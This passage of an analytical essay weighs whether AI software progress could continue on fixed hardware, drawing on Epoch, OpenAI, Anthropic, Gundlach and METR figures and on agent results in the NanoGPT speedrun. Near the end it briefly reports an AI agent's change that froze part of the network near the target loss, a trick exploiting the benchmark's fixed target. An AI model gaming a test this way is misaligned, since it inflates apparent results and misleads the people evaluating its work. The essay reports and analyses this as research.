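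A more basic problem, which perfect data would not fix, is that the residual measures how much methods improved while hardware was growing, and some of them improved because it was growing. Training compute has increased 4× to 5× a year since 2010, and the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3× a year, according to the more recent figures that Cunningham and colleagues list. Companies used those chips to test ideas and generate training data as well as to train larger models. No period in the record shows what the same researchers would have found with a constant number of machines.

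Ho found the problem through a sanity check that compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, at the end of 2024. If methods became 10× as efficient each year, DeepSeek-V3's should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet the two designs aren't so different, and it is hard to see where a factor of a million would come from.

Some of the measured software progress may come from methods whose efficiency gains grow with scale. A developer who adopts such a method once gains more efficiency with each larger training run, and the fit counts these gains as new algorithmic progress every year. Small-scale training experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggest that two such methods account for most of the measured progress. To the extent that this is true, much of that progress would end if the largest training run stopped growing, even if researchers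 kept having ideas at the same rate.

Better data could explain much of the rest. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and synthetic text from other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, but the usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed for an existing capability, which frees chips for other work, but by itself it doesn't improve the best model that the same hardware can produce.

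Companies now spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, and Ho thinks better environments alone might drive rapid software progress. That would weaken the case for a compute bottleneck. Nobody has measured whether data improvements also work better at larger scale.

In the growth models, replacing 3× with 10× raises the estimated return to research, but attributing part of the gain to larger runs lowers it. On balance, Ho considers a software-only explosion less likely than before looking into the evidence. Ho still puts the chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year once AI automates research at roughly 15%, within Davidson's range of 10–40% for a similar outcome.

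### A worked example with the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough version of the subtraction for recent models. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. With the slope of 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in compute, the yearly growth in effective compute is

e^(14/6.5) = e^2.15 ≈ 8.6

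If training compute grew 4.5× a year, software accounts for the remaining factor of 8.6 ÷ 4.5, or 1.9×. That is well below any of the central estimates above. The answer is very sensitive to the slope, which sits in an exponent, and to the growth of training compute, which for recent models is largely guesswork:

| Points per 2.7-fold increase in compute | Growth in effective compute per year | Software's part if training compute grows 4.5× | Software's part if it grows 2× |
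|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16× | 3.7× | 8.2× |
| 6.5 | 8.6× | 1.9× | 4.3× |
| 8 | 5.8× | 1.3× | 2.9× |
| 10 | 4.1× | 0.9× | 2.0× |

A value of 0.9 would mean that methods got worse, so a slope of 10 and compute growth of 4.5× can't both be right. The standard slope of 6.5 points per step has the same problem. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, which at that slope is a 2.5-fold gain in effective compute, less than the assumed growth in training compute alone. Either the slope is too high or training compute for these models grew more slowly than the long-run trend.

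Some evidence suggests slower growth in training compute. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. The earlier example of a 100-day run on 100,000 chips came to more than 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ho also observes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

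If training compute had not grown at all, the method would credit software with the full 8.6×. But the companies' total hardware was growing quickly, and they used much of it for the experiments behind the better methods. The compute used to develop a model could therefore have risen steeply even if the compute for its final training run had stayed the same.

People also express the split between software and hardware as shares of total progress. If software gains 3× a year and compute grows 4.5×, software contributes 42% of the growth in effective compute, measured in logarithms. If software gains 10× a year, it contributes 60%. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms at perhaps 60% or 80% of overall AI progress. That fits either the higher estimates of software progress or slower growth in compute. For the reasons already given, these shares don't measure how much progress would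 continue under a hardware freeze.

Epoch AI also finds that growth in the index's best score sped up in April 2024, to almost twice the rate of the two years before. A feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development could have caused this, but so could a single new method.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted later models. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models without reasoning and one for models with it. Reasoning brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. This looks more like one big change in method than a loop that keeps accelerating, although several steadily accelerating curves predicted almost as well.

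The three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The size of a point on the index also depends on the statistical model that combines the benchmarks, so some of the apparent acceleration could come from the scale itself.

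That analysis dates from April 2026, so it doesn't cover what has happened since. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is more recent, but its size is uncertain. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, in a post called *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Base models are models after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted AI companies to agree on limits to development based partly on pretraining loss, and released the figures as a first step.

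The loss here is log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models did not train on. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the right token. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A more recent model, the one that began producing what OpenAI calls groundbreaking results in mathematics, scored about 0.76, or 47%.

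*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of the 13 published models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast, by 0.156 a year, after that. At the later rate, loss falls more in nine months than it did in the previous four years.

The figures come without the training compute of each model, so nobody outside OpenAI can subtract its effect. A scaling law gives an idea of what the answer depends on. In the usual form, loss equals a floor, set by how unpredictable the text is, plus a term that shrinks as effective compute grows:

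loss = floor + k × (effective compute)^(−α)

The best-known such law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, implies an α of about 0.15. It describes general text, so its use for OpenAI's code is only an illustration. Take a fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76, and suppose that training compute grew fivefold in the meantime:

| Assumed floor | Growth in effective compute needed | Share that a fivefold rise in compute would explain |
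|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3× | All of it |
| 0.3 | 6× | 91% |
| 0.5 | 18× | 56% |
| 0.6 | 66× | 38% |

Pachocki says the floor is unknown, and that as models approach it, smaller improvements in loss will mean larger gains in intelligence. On these assumptions, compute could account for between about two fifths and all of the acceleration.

OpenAI attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investments in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. It does report that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pre-training as soon as 2027, but the loss data so far are weak evidence for that prediction.

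In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) proposes a history that would explain the kink without any feedback from AI. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing capacity it had not yet been able to use. The acceleration would then be largely delayed progress arriving all at once. gw doesn't claim the account is certainly true, but treats it as the default against which more exciting explanations should be judged.

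GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025 had similar losses. If OpenAI had tripled its efficiency every year between them and used all of the gain to lower loss, the same scaling law, with a floor of 0.5, predicts that loss would have fallen from GPT-4's 0.91 to about 0.76, even with no extra training compute. OpenAI didn't reach that level until 2026. It may have used some of the earlier efficiency gains to make models cheaper rather than better at prediction, so the flat loss curve doesn't prove that methods didn't improve.

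The kink could also be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord is concerned about this, though Mowshowitz doubts it, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. One worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to guess. Loss per token would rise even if the model were equally good. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the chart understates progress from 2023 to 2025 and makes the fall in 2026 look steeper by comparison, though the tokenizer change came too early to have caused that fall.

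Code is also a narrow test, because a company that adds more code to its training text will predict code better without an equal gain on everything else. But Microsoft ran its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample, with the same tokenizer, and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. At least one other developer has therefore reached losses well below those of 2025, which makes it less likely that the drop is purely an artefact.

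### Anthropic's curve and the gains that loss misses

Anthropic responded on 4 December 2026 by publishing its own loss curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve runs from the first Claude model to recent internal ones, according to Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Loss falls over time at both companies, but only the shapes of the curves are comparable because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

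Kaplan's main objection is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The figures that IT之家 reports from his post make the point well. They set pretraining loss beside Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Capability rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. Across three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5 to 3.7, capability rose from 130 to 140 with almost identical losses. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3, although it clearly had the best base model of the four in the table.

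At 6.5 points per step, the 22-point gain is equivalent to a 30-fold increase in effective compute, and it took about a year. A developer can evidently make very large gains without a better base model. Those gains may still require more hardware, because reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and a reasoning model uses more inference compute for each answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Without those laws, or figures for the compute that went into o1 and o3, there is no way to tell how much of the 30-fold gain came from the new method and how much from the chips that ran it.

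## Experiments that train old and new methods at different scales

Unlike the record of released models, a training experiment can separate the effect of better methods from that of more chips. Researchers train models with an old method and a new one on the same text, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same result. Repeating the comparison with more compute shows whether the new method's advantage depends on the size of the run.

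### Compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale

A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for the same result. Researchers usually state it as one number, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of compute. If the old method needs compute C to reach some level of performance and the new one needs C ÷ f(C), then f(C) is the gain at that scale.

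If f(C) is 2 for every C, the method helps both a student and OpenAI as much as doubling their chips would. If f(C) rises with C, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, which might save the student a third of the compute and OpenAI nine tenths.

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline. This would be true even for a series of models that used more compute each year but included no new inventions. Suppose all of them are transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, and use mixture of experts, a variant in which only part of the network works on each token. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the models' efficiency relative to LSTMs, an older design, would grow by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a constant factor of two.

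### Small changes to a small transformer

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Their transformer had 3.6 million weights, about one four-hundredth as many as the largest GPT-2. They measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss with an older or simpler component:

| Newer component | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
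| Rescaling the network's intermediate values before each step instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a more elaborate rule for adjusting the weights | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of each token's position | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside each layer | 1.17× |
| A simpler formula for the rescaling | 1.09× |
| Different schedules for the size of the adjustments | under 1.05× |

Efficiency gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply when combined. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to approximate a 2017 transformer, the product of the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency. The measured loss was 1.33-fold using curves fitted through many runs, or 2.7-fold using individual training curves. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably perform worse than in the Model T. When developers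 have tuned parts to work together, swapping out just one makes it look more valuable than it is. If an AI system finds a hundred small improvements, their combined gain should therefore be much smaller than the product of the separate gains.

The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale. Adding generous estimates from other studies for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers brings the total gain to about 76×. Ho and colleagues inferred a 22,000-fold gain from released models, which is about 290 times as large. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also estimates that, excluding the transformer itself, the core learning algorithm has probably improved by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

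### LSTMs against transformers

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the missing factor by training transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can access every earlier token directly. The researchers trained all the models on the same web text and tuned the learning rate separately for each design.

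Gundlach and colleagues put the floor, the part of the loss that no model can remove, at 1.9 and fitted a power of compute to the rest:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The exponents matter most here because they make the LSTM's compute disadvantage grow as the target loss falls. At a loss of 3.4 above the floor, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At 2.5 above the floor, it needed 29 times as much. Getting from 3.4 to 2.5 means cutting the excess loss by a factor of 1.36, which takes a transformer 1.36^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much compute, and an LSTM 1.36^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much. The gap therefore widens by a factor of 3.6, and it will widen by the same factor again if the excess loss is cut by another factor of 1.36.

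The fitted curves give a gain of about 77× for the transformer at the scale of 2017, when it appeared. Ho and colleagues had attributed 60× to the transformer using a completely different method, so the figure is not just an artifact of using small models. The transformer with 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's. Most later design changes somewhat reduced the compute needed for training at every size, without changing how fast models improve with scale.

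### From Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling

The other scale-dependent improvement is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. A developer can spend a fixed amount of compute on a large model that trains on little text or on a smaller one that trains on more. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion.

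For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model with 6 trillion weights and 260 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla formula gives 120 billion weights and 14 trillion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla law is correct and work out how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. Their formula gives these gains for switching:

| Size of training run (FLOP) | Gain from switching to Chinchilla |
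|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10²² | 3.7× |
| 10²⁴ | 18× |
| 10²⁵ | 46× |

Switching from the Kaplan rule gains nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but at 10²⁵ FLOP it is equivalent to having 46 times as many chips. This assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022. For many models, the ratio of parameters to training data is not known outside the company, so the calculation gives the possible gain from the switch, which may be larger than the actual gain.

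### A long extrapolation from tiny models

Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers with Kaplan proportions improves training efficiency by 352×, the Chinchilla proportions by another 3.7×, and all the improvements that don't depend on scale by another 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The 22,000× gain from the historical record is 6.5 times as large.

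Measured on a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, and the transformer alone for 72%. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20×, less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues credit to a decade of Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips.

The weakness is that the conclusion extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest run, a model with 29 million weights trained on 40 tokens per weight, took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 estimate is for about 65,000 times as much compute. Even with the curves pinned to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP, a 25% change in the difference between the two exponents would lower the total to 485× or raise it to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the total. The claim that large gains depend on scale is therefore much better supported than the figure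 of 3,360×.

The LSTM curve is the less certain of the two. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers but hardly any time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. Gundlach and colleagues used one-layer LSTMs because two layers did worse in their runs, but that result may not hold for models a thousand times larger.

Other evidence suggests that they understate the role of scale. They count mixture of experts as a fixed gain of 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found 7× at 10²² FLOP and another that found 20× at 10²⁰. The two studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it keeps growing with compute. A reader commenting on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's LessWrong post about the paper, argues that the studies behind the lower estimate missed the full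 advantage because they didn't train each design with its own best ratio of text to weights.

The experiments also stop at methods from 2023 and measure only pretraining loss, so they don't cover the reinforcement learning behind much of the progress since then. Forethought argues in its notes that reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too. A model has to succeed at some attempts before training can reinforce the successes, and small models plateau far lower than large ones. Without published scaling laws for reinforcement learning, this remains a guess.

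### Better text against better models

Gundlach and colleagues used the same data set in every run, so they couldn't test whether better text matters more than better networks. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and a public collection of training text. They then trained models using combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, or about nine hours on one leading chip at 30% of its peak speed.

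Losses on different data sets aren't comparable, so Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, which makes the results noisier. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0× gain over the six years, and better model recipes gave 3.7×. The two gains were mostly independent, since the sum of a model effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. If these efficiency gains multiply, the total is about 44×, or 1.9× a year.

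This is fairly good news for a company with fixed chips, because in a run of the same size, the newest methods matched what the older ones would achieve with 44 times as much compute. The comparison starts after the switch to transformers, so the gain doesn't depend on that one invention. Patel and Han also relay a suggestion from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could speed up this kind of work, because they can try different data and see how the resulting model performs.

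The gain from data may be smaller in large models, though. A small model has little capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot. A large model can train on mediocre text without much harm, and strict filtering would leave it so little text that it would have to repeat the same material dozens of times. That works worse than training on a larger collection of lower average quality. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought's notes cite, claims that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A leading company whose chip supply stopped growing would still be training very large models, so the 12× gain may not carry over to it.

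Patel and Han also warn that the 3.7× is not the full value of work on models. Much of that work made larger runs possible by keeping training stable and fitting the model into memory. A company that never trains a larger model gains much less from such work, so if its chips were fixed, its researchers would have to work on something else. They might turn to data, but the supply of human text is limited, and Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can extend it. Cunningham and colleagues expect data filtering to give a one-time boost, while AI systems might help produce more and better post-training material.

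### How much new methods give without larger runs

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation could substantially slow algorithmic progress. In its notes, Forethought estimates the size of this effect using figures from an earlier version of the paper. With compute growing as it did from 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months, or 3.3× a year. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have doubled about every 13 months, or 1.9× a year, and nearly all of that gain would have come from the transformer.

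The difference between 3.3× and 1.9× matters for the growth models. If research effort grew threefold a year, 3.3× implies a return to research of about 1.1, and 1.9× implies about 0.6. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, acceleration would sustain itself at a return of 0.6 only if each extra point on the capabilities index raised research effort by about 26%, instead of 15%.

But after a freeze at today's level, the company could still train models with far more than 10¹⁸ FLOP. A method discovered after the freeze would still improve training at the scale of today's largest runs. The company would miss only any further gain from using the method at larger scales.

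In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale-dependence makes a software intelligence explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small if companies measure progress the way he guesses they do. His example uses invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Using the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, the company calculates that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain from the new methods is therefore 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3×.

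To simulate a freeze, the company should instead use the 2026 methods to train a model with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5×. The correction is modest because the baseline is only a year old, so only one year of compute growth can inflate the figure. The transformer's growing lead over the LSTM doesn't affect this comparison, since both years' models are transformers.

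Davidson is right that a recent baseline removes most of the distortion, but whether the rest is small enough to ignore depends on how close the return to research is to 1. If research effort grows threefold a year, an annual gain of 3.3× implies a return of 1.1, while correcting the gain to 2.5× lowers the return to 0.83. In the simplest growth model, that modest correction is enough to change the prediction from accelerating progress to slowing progress. If companies gain 10× a year, as rumoured, the same proportional correction to the logarithm of the gain leaves 5.8× and a return of 1.6. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the figures needed for both calculations, which would settle this part of the argument.

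His correction also covers only the payoff from methods the company has already found, and it might have found fewer without the experiments that a growing stock of chips allowed. A University of Chicago team reviewed the literature and ran some small tests. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team member reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. The team concludes that a software-only explosion would be harder to achieve than it might seem.

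Only one of the two big improvements in the Gundlach experiments shows up clearly in a direct comparison at small scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM even in tiny models, so noticing the improvement didn't require a large cluster. The Chinchilla proportions make no difference at 10¹⁹ FLOP and very little at 10²⁰, so a direct comparison at that size would have missed them.

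Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by measuring slopes. Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents in three days on eight V100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2017. AI researchers could run thousands of such tests on the machines a large company already owns. However, the Kaplan rule was also extrapolated from small runs, and later work traced its error partly to their size. Small tests can produce a shortlist, but researchers still have to check it in large runs.

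### Research aimed at small runs

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues set out the most extreme version of dependence on scale. In the usual model, capability C (no longer compute) is the product of algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T:

C = A × T

In the extreme model, algorithms help only as far as there is compute to make use of them:

C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T both start at 100 in arbitrary units, C is 10,000 in both models. If AI researchers then raise A to 10,000 while the chips stay fixed, capability rises to 1,000,000 in the usual model but stays at 10,000 in the extreme model, because min(A, T) is still 100. If the company later gets ten times as many chips, T rises to 1,000 and capability in the extreme model rises a hundredfold, to 1,000,000. In that model, research on fixed chips would produce methods that don't improve AI until more chips arrive.

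Cunningham and colleagues do not think this has to happen. Companies may have developed methods suited to large runs because their runs kept growing. They had little reason to look for the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. A company that expected its chips to stay fixed would look for it, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

Suppose a company can afford to develop only one of two methods. The first reduces training compute by 1.5× at today's scale and by 6× in runs a hundred times larger. The second reduces it by 2.5× at any scale. A company that expects to grow picks the first, so the historical record shows a 6× gain. An economist who estimates progress under a chip freeze from that method's gain at today's scale predicts 1.5×. But a company with frozen chips would have picked the second method and gained 2.5×. In this example, the freeze slows progress, but by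 less than the economist predicts.

How much this helps depends on how many good methods save compute at every scale, and the evidence is mixed. The small changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested worked about equally well at every scale they tried, but four of them together gave a gain of only 1.33×. Companies also had good reason to look for such methods all along, because they reduce the compute needed for the largest runs too. However, algorithms for matching GPT-2 have improved 700-fold since 2019, or about 2.5× a year. Growing runs can't have inflated that figure, because the target is small and fixed.

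Forethought's notes add that scale-dependence could make an explosion more likely. If each increase in compute makes new methods possible, past progress is a poor guide to how much the next ones will offer. Many methods that were unavailable at 10²⁷ FLOP might be available in an explosion that began with runs of 10³² FLOP. This is speculative, but it means that the amount of compute available when chip growth stops could matter as much as the fact that it stops.

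Anthropic's recent experience suggests that making the largest training runs bigger matters less than it used to. According to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed a large part of the recent capability gains to better algorithms, and thinks progress could keep speeding up without much larger runs as AI does more of the algorithmic research. Anthropic has not published which algorithms these were or how much each contributed.

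## Experiments in which AI agents improve code on fixed hardware

A few public experiments come close to testing self-improvement without new machines. The organisers fix the chips and the training target, let AI agents rewrite the code that trains a small model, and measure how much faster the training gets. These experiments show what agents can improve without extra hardware, but they test only part of the self-improvement loop, because the model being trained is tiny and isn't the one doing the research.

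### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best documented of these tests is the NanoGPT speedrun, an open competition that began in May 2024. Contributors compete to train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million weights, to a loss of 3.28 on a held-out sample of web text in the least time. They must use one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, but they can change the network, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights) and the low-level code that runs on the chips.

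The first record was about 45 minutes. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 successive records, bringing the time below 90 seconds. In June, according to Wang (2026), AI work by the company Recursive lowered it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. That is about 35 times as fast as the first record, on the same hardware.

In April, METR (2026) sorted the 77 records by where their ideas came from. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted from earlier work contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented contributed a factor of only 1.6. Most of the speedup came from applying research that other people had already done. A company trying to improve its models on fixed chips could borrow ideas in the same way for a while, but the leading companies have fewer to borrow. Invention became more common over time,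 accounting for one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. One agent combined two operations on the chip so that intermediate results didn't go through memory, which saved about 0.9%. Another found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months. METR rates all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but notes that recent human records are similar. Nobody has disclosed how much computing the agents used or how many attempts failed.

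Even this was a big change from 2025, when agents struggled to reproduce improvements that people had already found. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) gave agents the previous record's code, sometimes with detailed hints about the next step.

### How much newer chips contributed

Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold gain since 2019 in matching GPT-2. The figure comes from an estimate by Parker Whitfill, which METR describes as a speedup in training time on fixed hardware, so it includes no gains from newer chips. Part of the speedup comes from doing the same arithmetic faster, for example with shorter number formats. Measured only by the number of FLOPs, efficiency improved by 1.6× to 1.7× a year, or roughly 30- to 40-fold over the seven years.

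The cost of matching the largest GPT-2 has fallen about 600-fold, partly because of better chips. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026), by OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, compares the original training run with his own code, nanochat. OpenAI used 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for 168 hours at $8 an hour each, about $43,000 in all. Nanochat takes about three hours on a rented eight-chip server, which costs $73, and the resulting model scores slightly higher on a combination of 22 benchmarks (Karpathy, quoted in Willison, 2026).

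In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach (2026) breaks down the first part of this fall in cost, up to a 2024 replication that cost $672. The price of a FLOP on rented chips fell about tenfold. The replication needed a third as many FLOPs because it used better text and repeated it less. The remaining factor of about 2.25 probably came from using more of each chip's peak speed.

If newer chips account for a factor of 10 in the 600-fold fall, software and data account for a factor of about 60. This split is rough because Gundlach uses a peak speed that the H100 reaches only with shortcuts such as 8-bit numbers. At the 16-bit precision more common in training, newer chips account for a factor of about 5, and software and data for about 120.

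Both software estimates are well below 700. One likely reason is the baseline, since OpenAI's original run used code that suited its chips, whereas code from 2019 would leave much of an H100 idle. The lower figures therefore better indicate how much new software can save on machines a company already uses well.

### What agents achieve for the money

In July, METR (2026) proposed comparing agents with people on such problems by measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person on budgets below the horizon and worse value on budgets above it.

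To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the speedrun's most prolific contributors. They recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also took a language model's estimates for all the recent records, raised them to correct for underestimation, and got about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% speedup costs roughly $2,500.

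The cost of a 1% speedup hardly changed as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. In the Jones equation, that means β was about zero over this range, so ideas weren't getting harder to find. If that held for AI research in general, progress would accelerate even if better AI increased research effort only modestly. METR doubts that β would stay near zero over a wider range. Before January 2025, when contributors could still import known techniques, a 1% speedup had cost only about $200.

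METR then gave six models the 78th record, which takes 85.56 seconds, and let each work on it for up to five days and $10,000. Each agent had 32 H100s for its experiments. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no speedup that held up when METR measured again, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. At the estimated human rate, a 1.5% speedup costs about $3,750, so an agent that spends the full $10,000 to reach it costs more than people would, even if its first few hundred dollars are well spent.

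The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate for human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR attributes much of this to a wasteful set-up in which agents had constant access to four servers, so the high share is weak evidence that compute was the bottleneck. METR expects a better set-up to produce the same gains for less money, but not much larger gains. The human contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on computing for all their records, and one of them said the bottleneck was ideas. Tests on a model this small cost so little that a lack of good ideas limits progress more than hardware does.

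The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes that made up about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He would have rejected one that froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. Tricks like this exploit the specific target loss and would stop working if it changed. He liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads the training text, which is the kind of change people often contribute.

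METR tested agents working alone, but a person working with an agent might do better than either would alone. The Indian Express reports that much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic came from researchers using AI as an assistant.

### The apple-picking model

A simple model can explain why agents beat people on small budgets and lose on large ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, treat the improvements nobody has found yet as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them but pick slowly. An agent picks faster for the same money but can reach only the lower branches, which hold a share λ of the apples. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in the Jones equation.) Let x_H and x_A be the money spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A the rates at which they find apples. The share of apples left on the tree is

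λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

The part with λ covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the part with 1 − λ covers the high ones, where spending on agents makes no difference.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and picks ten times as fast as a person, with r_A at 1 and r_H at 0.1 for each $1,000 spent:

| Money spent | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by a person alone |
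|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is $3,400. Spending another $3,400 on the agent adds only about 1% of the apples, because few are left within its reach. The best plan is to stop earlier, after about $1,350, when another dollar spent on a person starts to yield more than one spent on the agent.

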